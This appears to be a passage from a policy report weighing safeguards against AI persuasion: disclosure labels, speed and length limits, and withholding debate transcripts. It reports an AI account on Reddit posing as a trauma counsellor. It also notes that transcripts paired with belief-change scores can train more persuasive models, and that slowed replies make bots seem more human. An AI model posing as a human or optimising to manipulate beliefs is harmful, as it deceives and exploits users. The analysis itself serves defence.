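The AI Act also requires developers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule is due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

Telling people they are dealing with AI does little to make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to reduce their impact. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues and the debates that Tomaino describes, where people who thought they were talking to a chatbot were no harder to persuade.

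A label can still prevent particular lies. An account labelled as an AI can't pose as a trauma counsellor, as an AI account did on Reddit, or as someone looking for love. Fraudsters will ignore a labelling rule, but a platform that finds an unlabelled chatbot can remove it without proving that its arguments were misleading. For a chatbot that argues openly, it may be more useful to disclose who is paying for it and what they have told it to argue.

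### Making AI reply more slowly and briefly

Limits on speed and length have better experimental support, since they reduced AI's persuasiveness to the level of the coached debaters. Even with these limits, everyone would have access to a persuader as good as a champion debater at any hour. The limits would also annoy users of ordinary assistants, who often want a long answer quickly. They would make more sense for a campaign's chatbot.

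The experiment also shows that asking a model to be brief isn't enough, so a platform would have to enforce a length limit itself. The researchers adjusted the instructions every day to bring the average length close to the debaters', because some models kept exceeding the target and others fell short.

Slowing the AI down also made people rate it about 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale of how human it seemed. A rule that made chatbots slow and brief could therefore make undisclosed ones harder to spot, which is a reason to combine it with disclosure.

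### Withholding the conversations that could train a persuader

AISI doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties. One reason is privacy, since people often reveal personal information in these conversations. The other is that someone could use the transcripts, paired with a record of how much each person's opinion changed, to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their 2026 experiments, along with measurements they computed from the rest.

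This safeguard acts directly on training and search, because these transcripts come with the before-and-after measure of belief that most recordings lack.

Withholding the training conversations makes a persuader more expensive to train, but some developers could still afford it. The reward model in the 2025 study learned from 56,283 conversations. At $3 each, collecting that many would cost about $170,000, which might stop a hobbyist or a small group of fraudsters but not a government. A company with a popular chatbot already has conversations and would only need to ask some of its users what they believed.

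The policy also hinders defenders, because outside researchers can't examine the full transcripts to find out which tactics worked or train software to recognise them. AISI could reduce this problem by letting approved researchers study the transcripts on its own computers without taking copies away. That would be harder to arrange than publishing everything, but it would keep the data from people who want to train a persuader.
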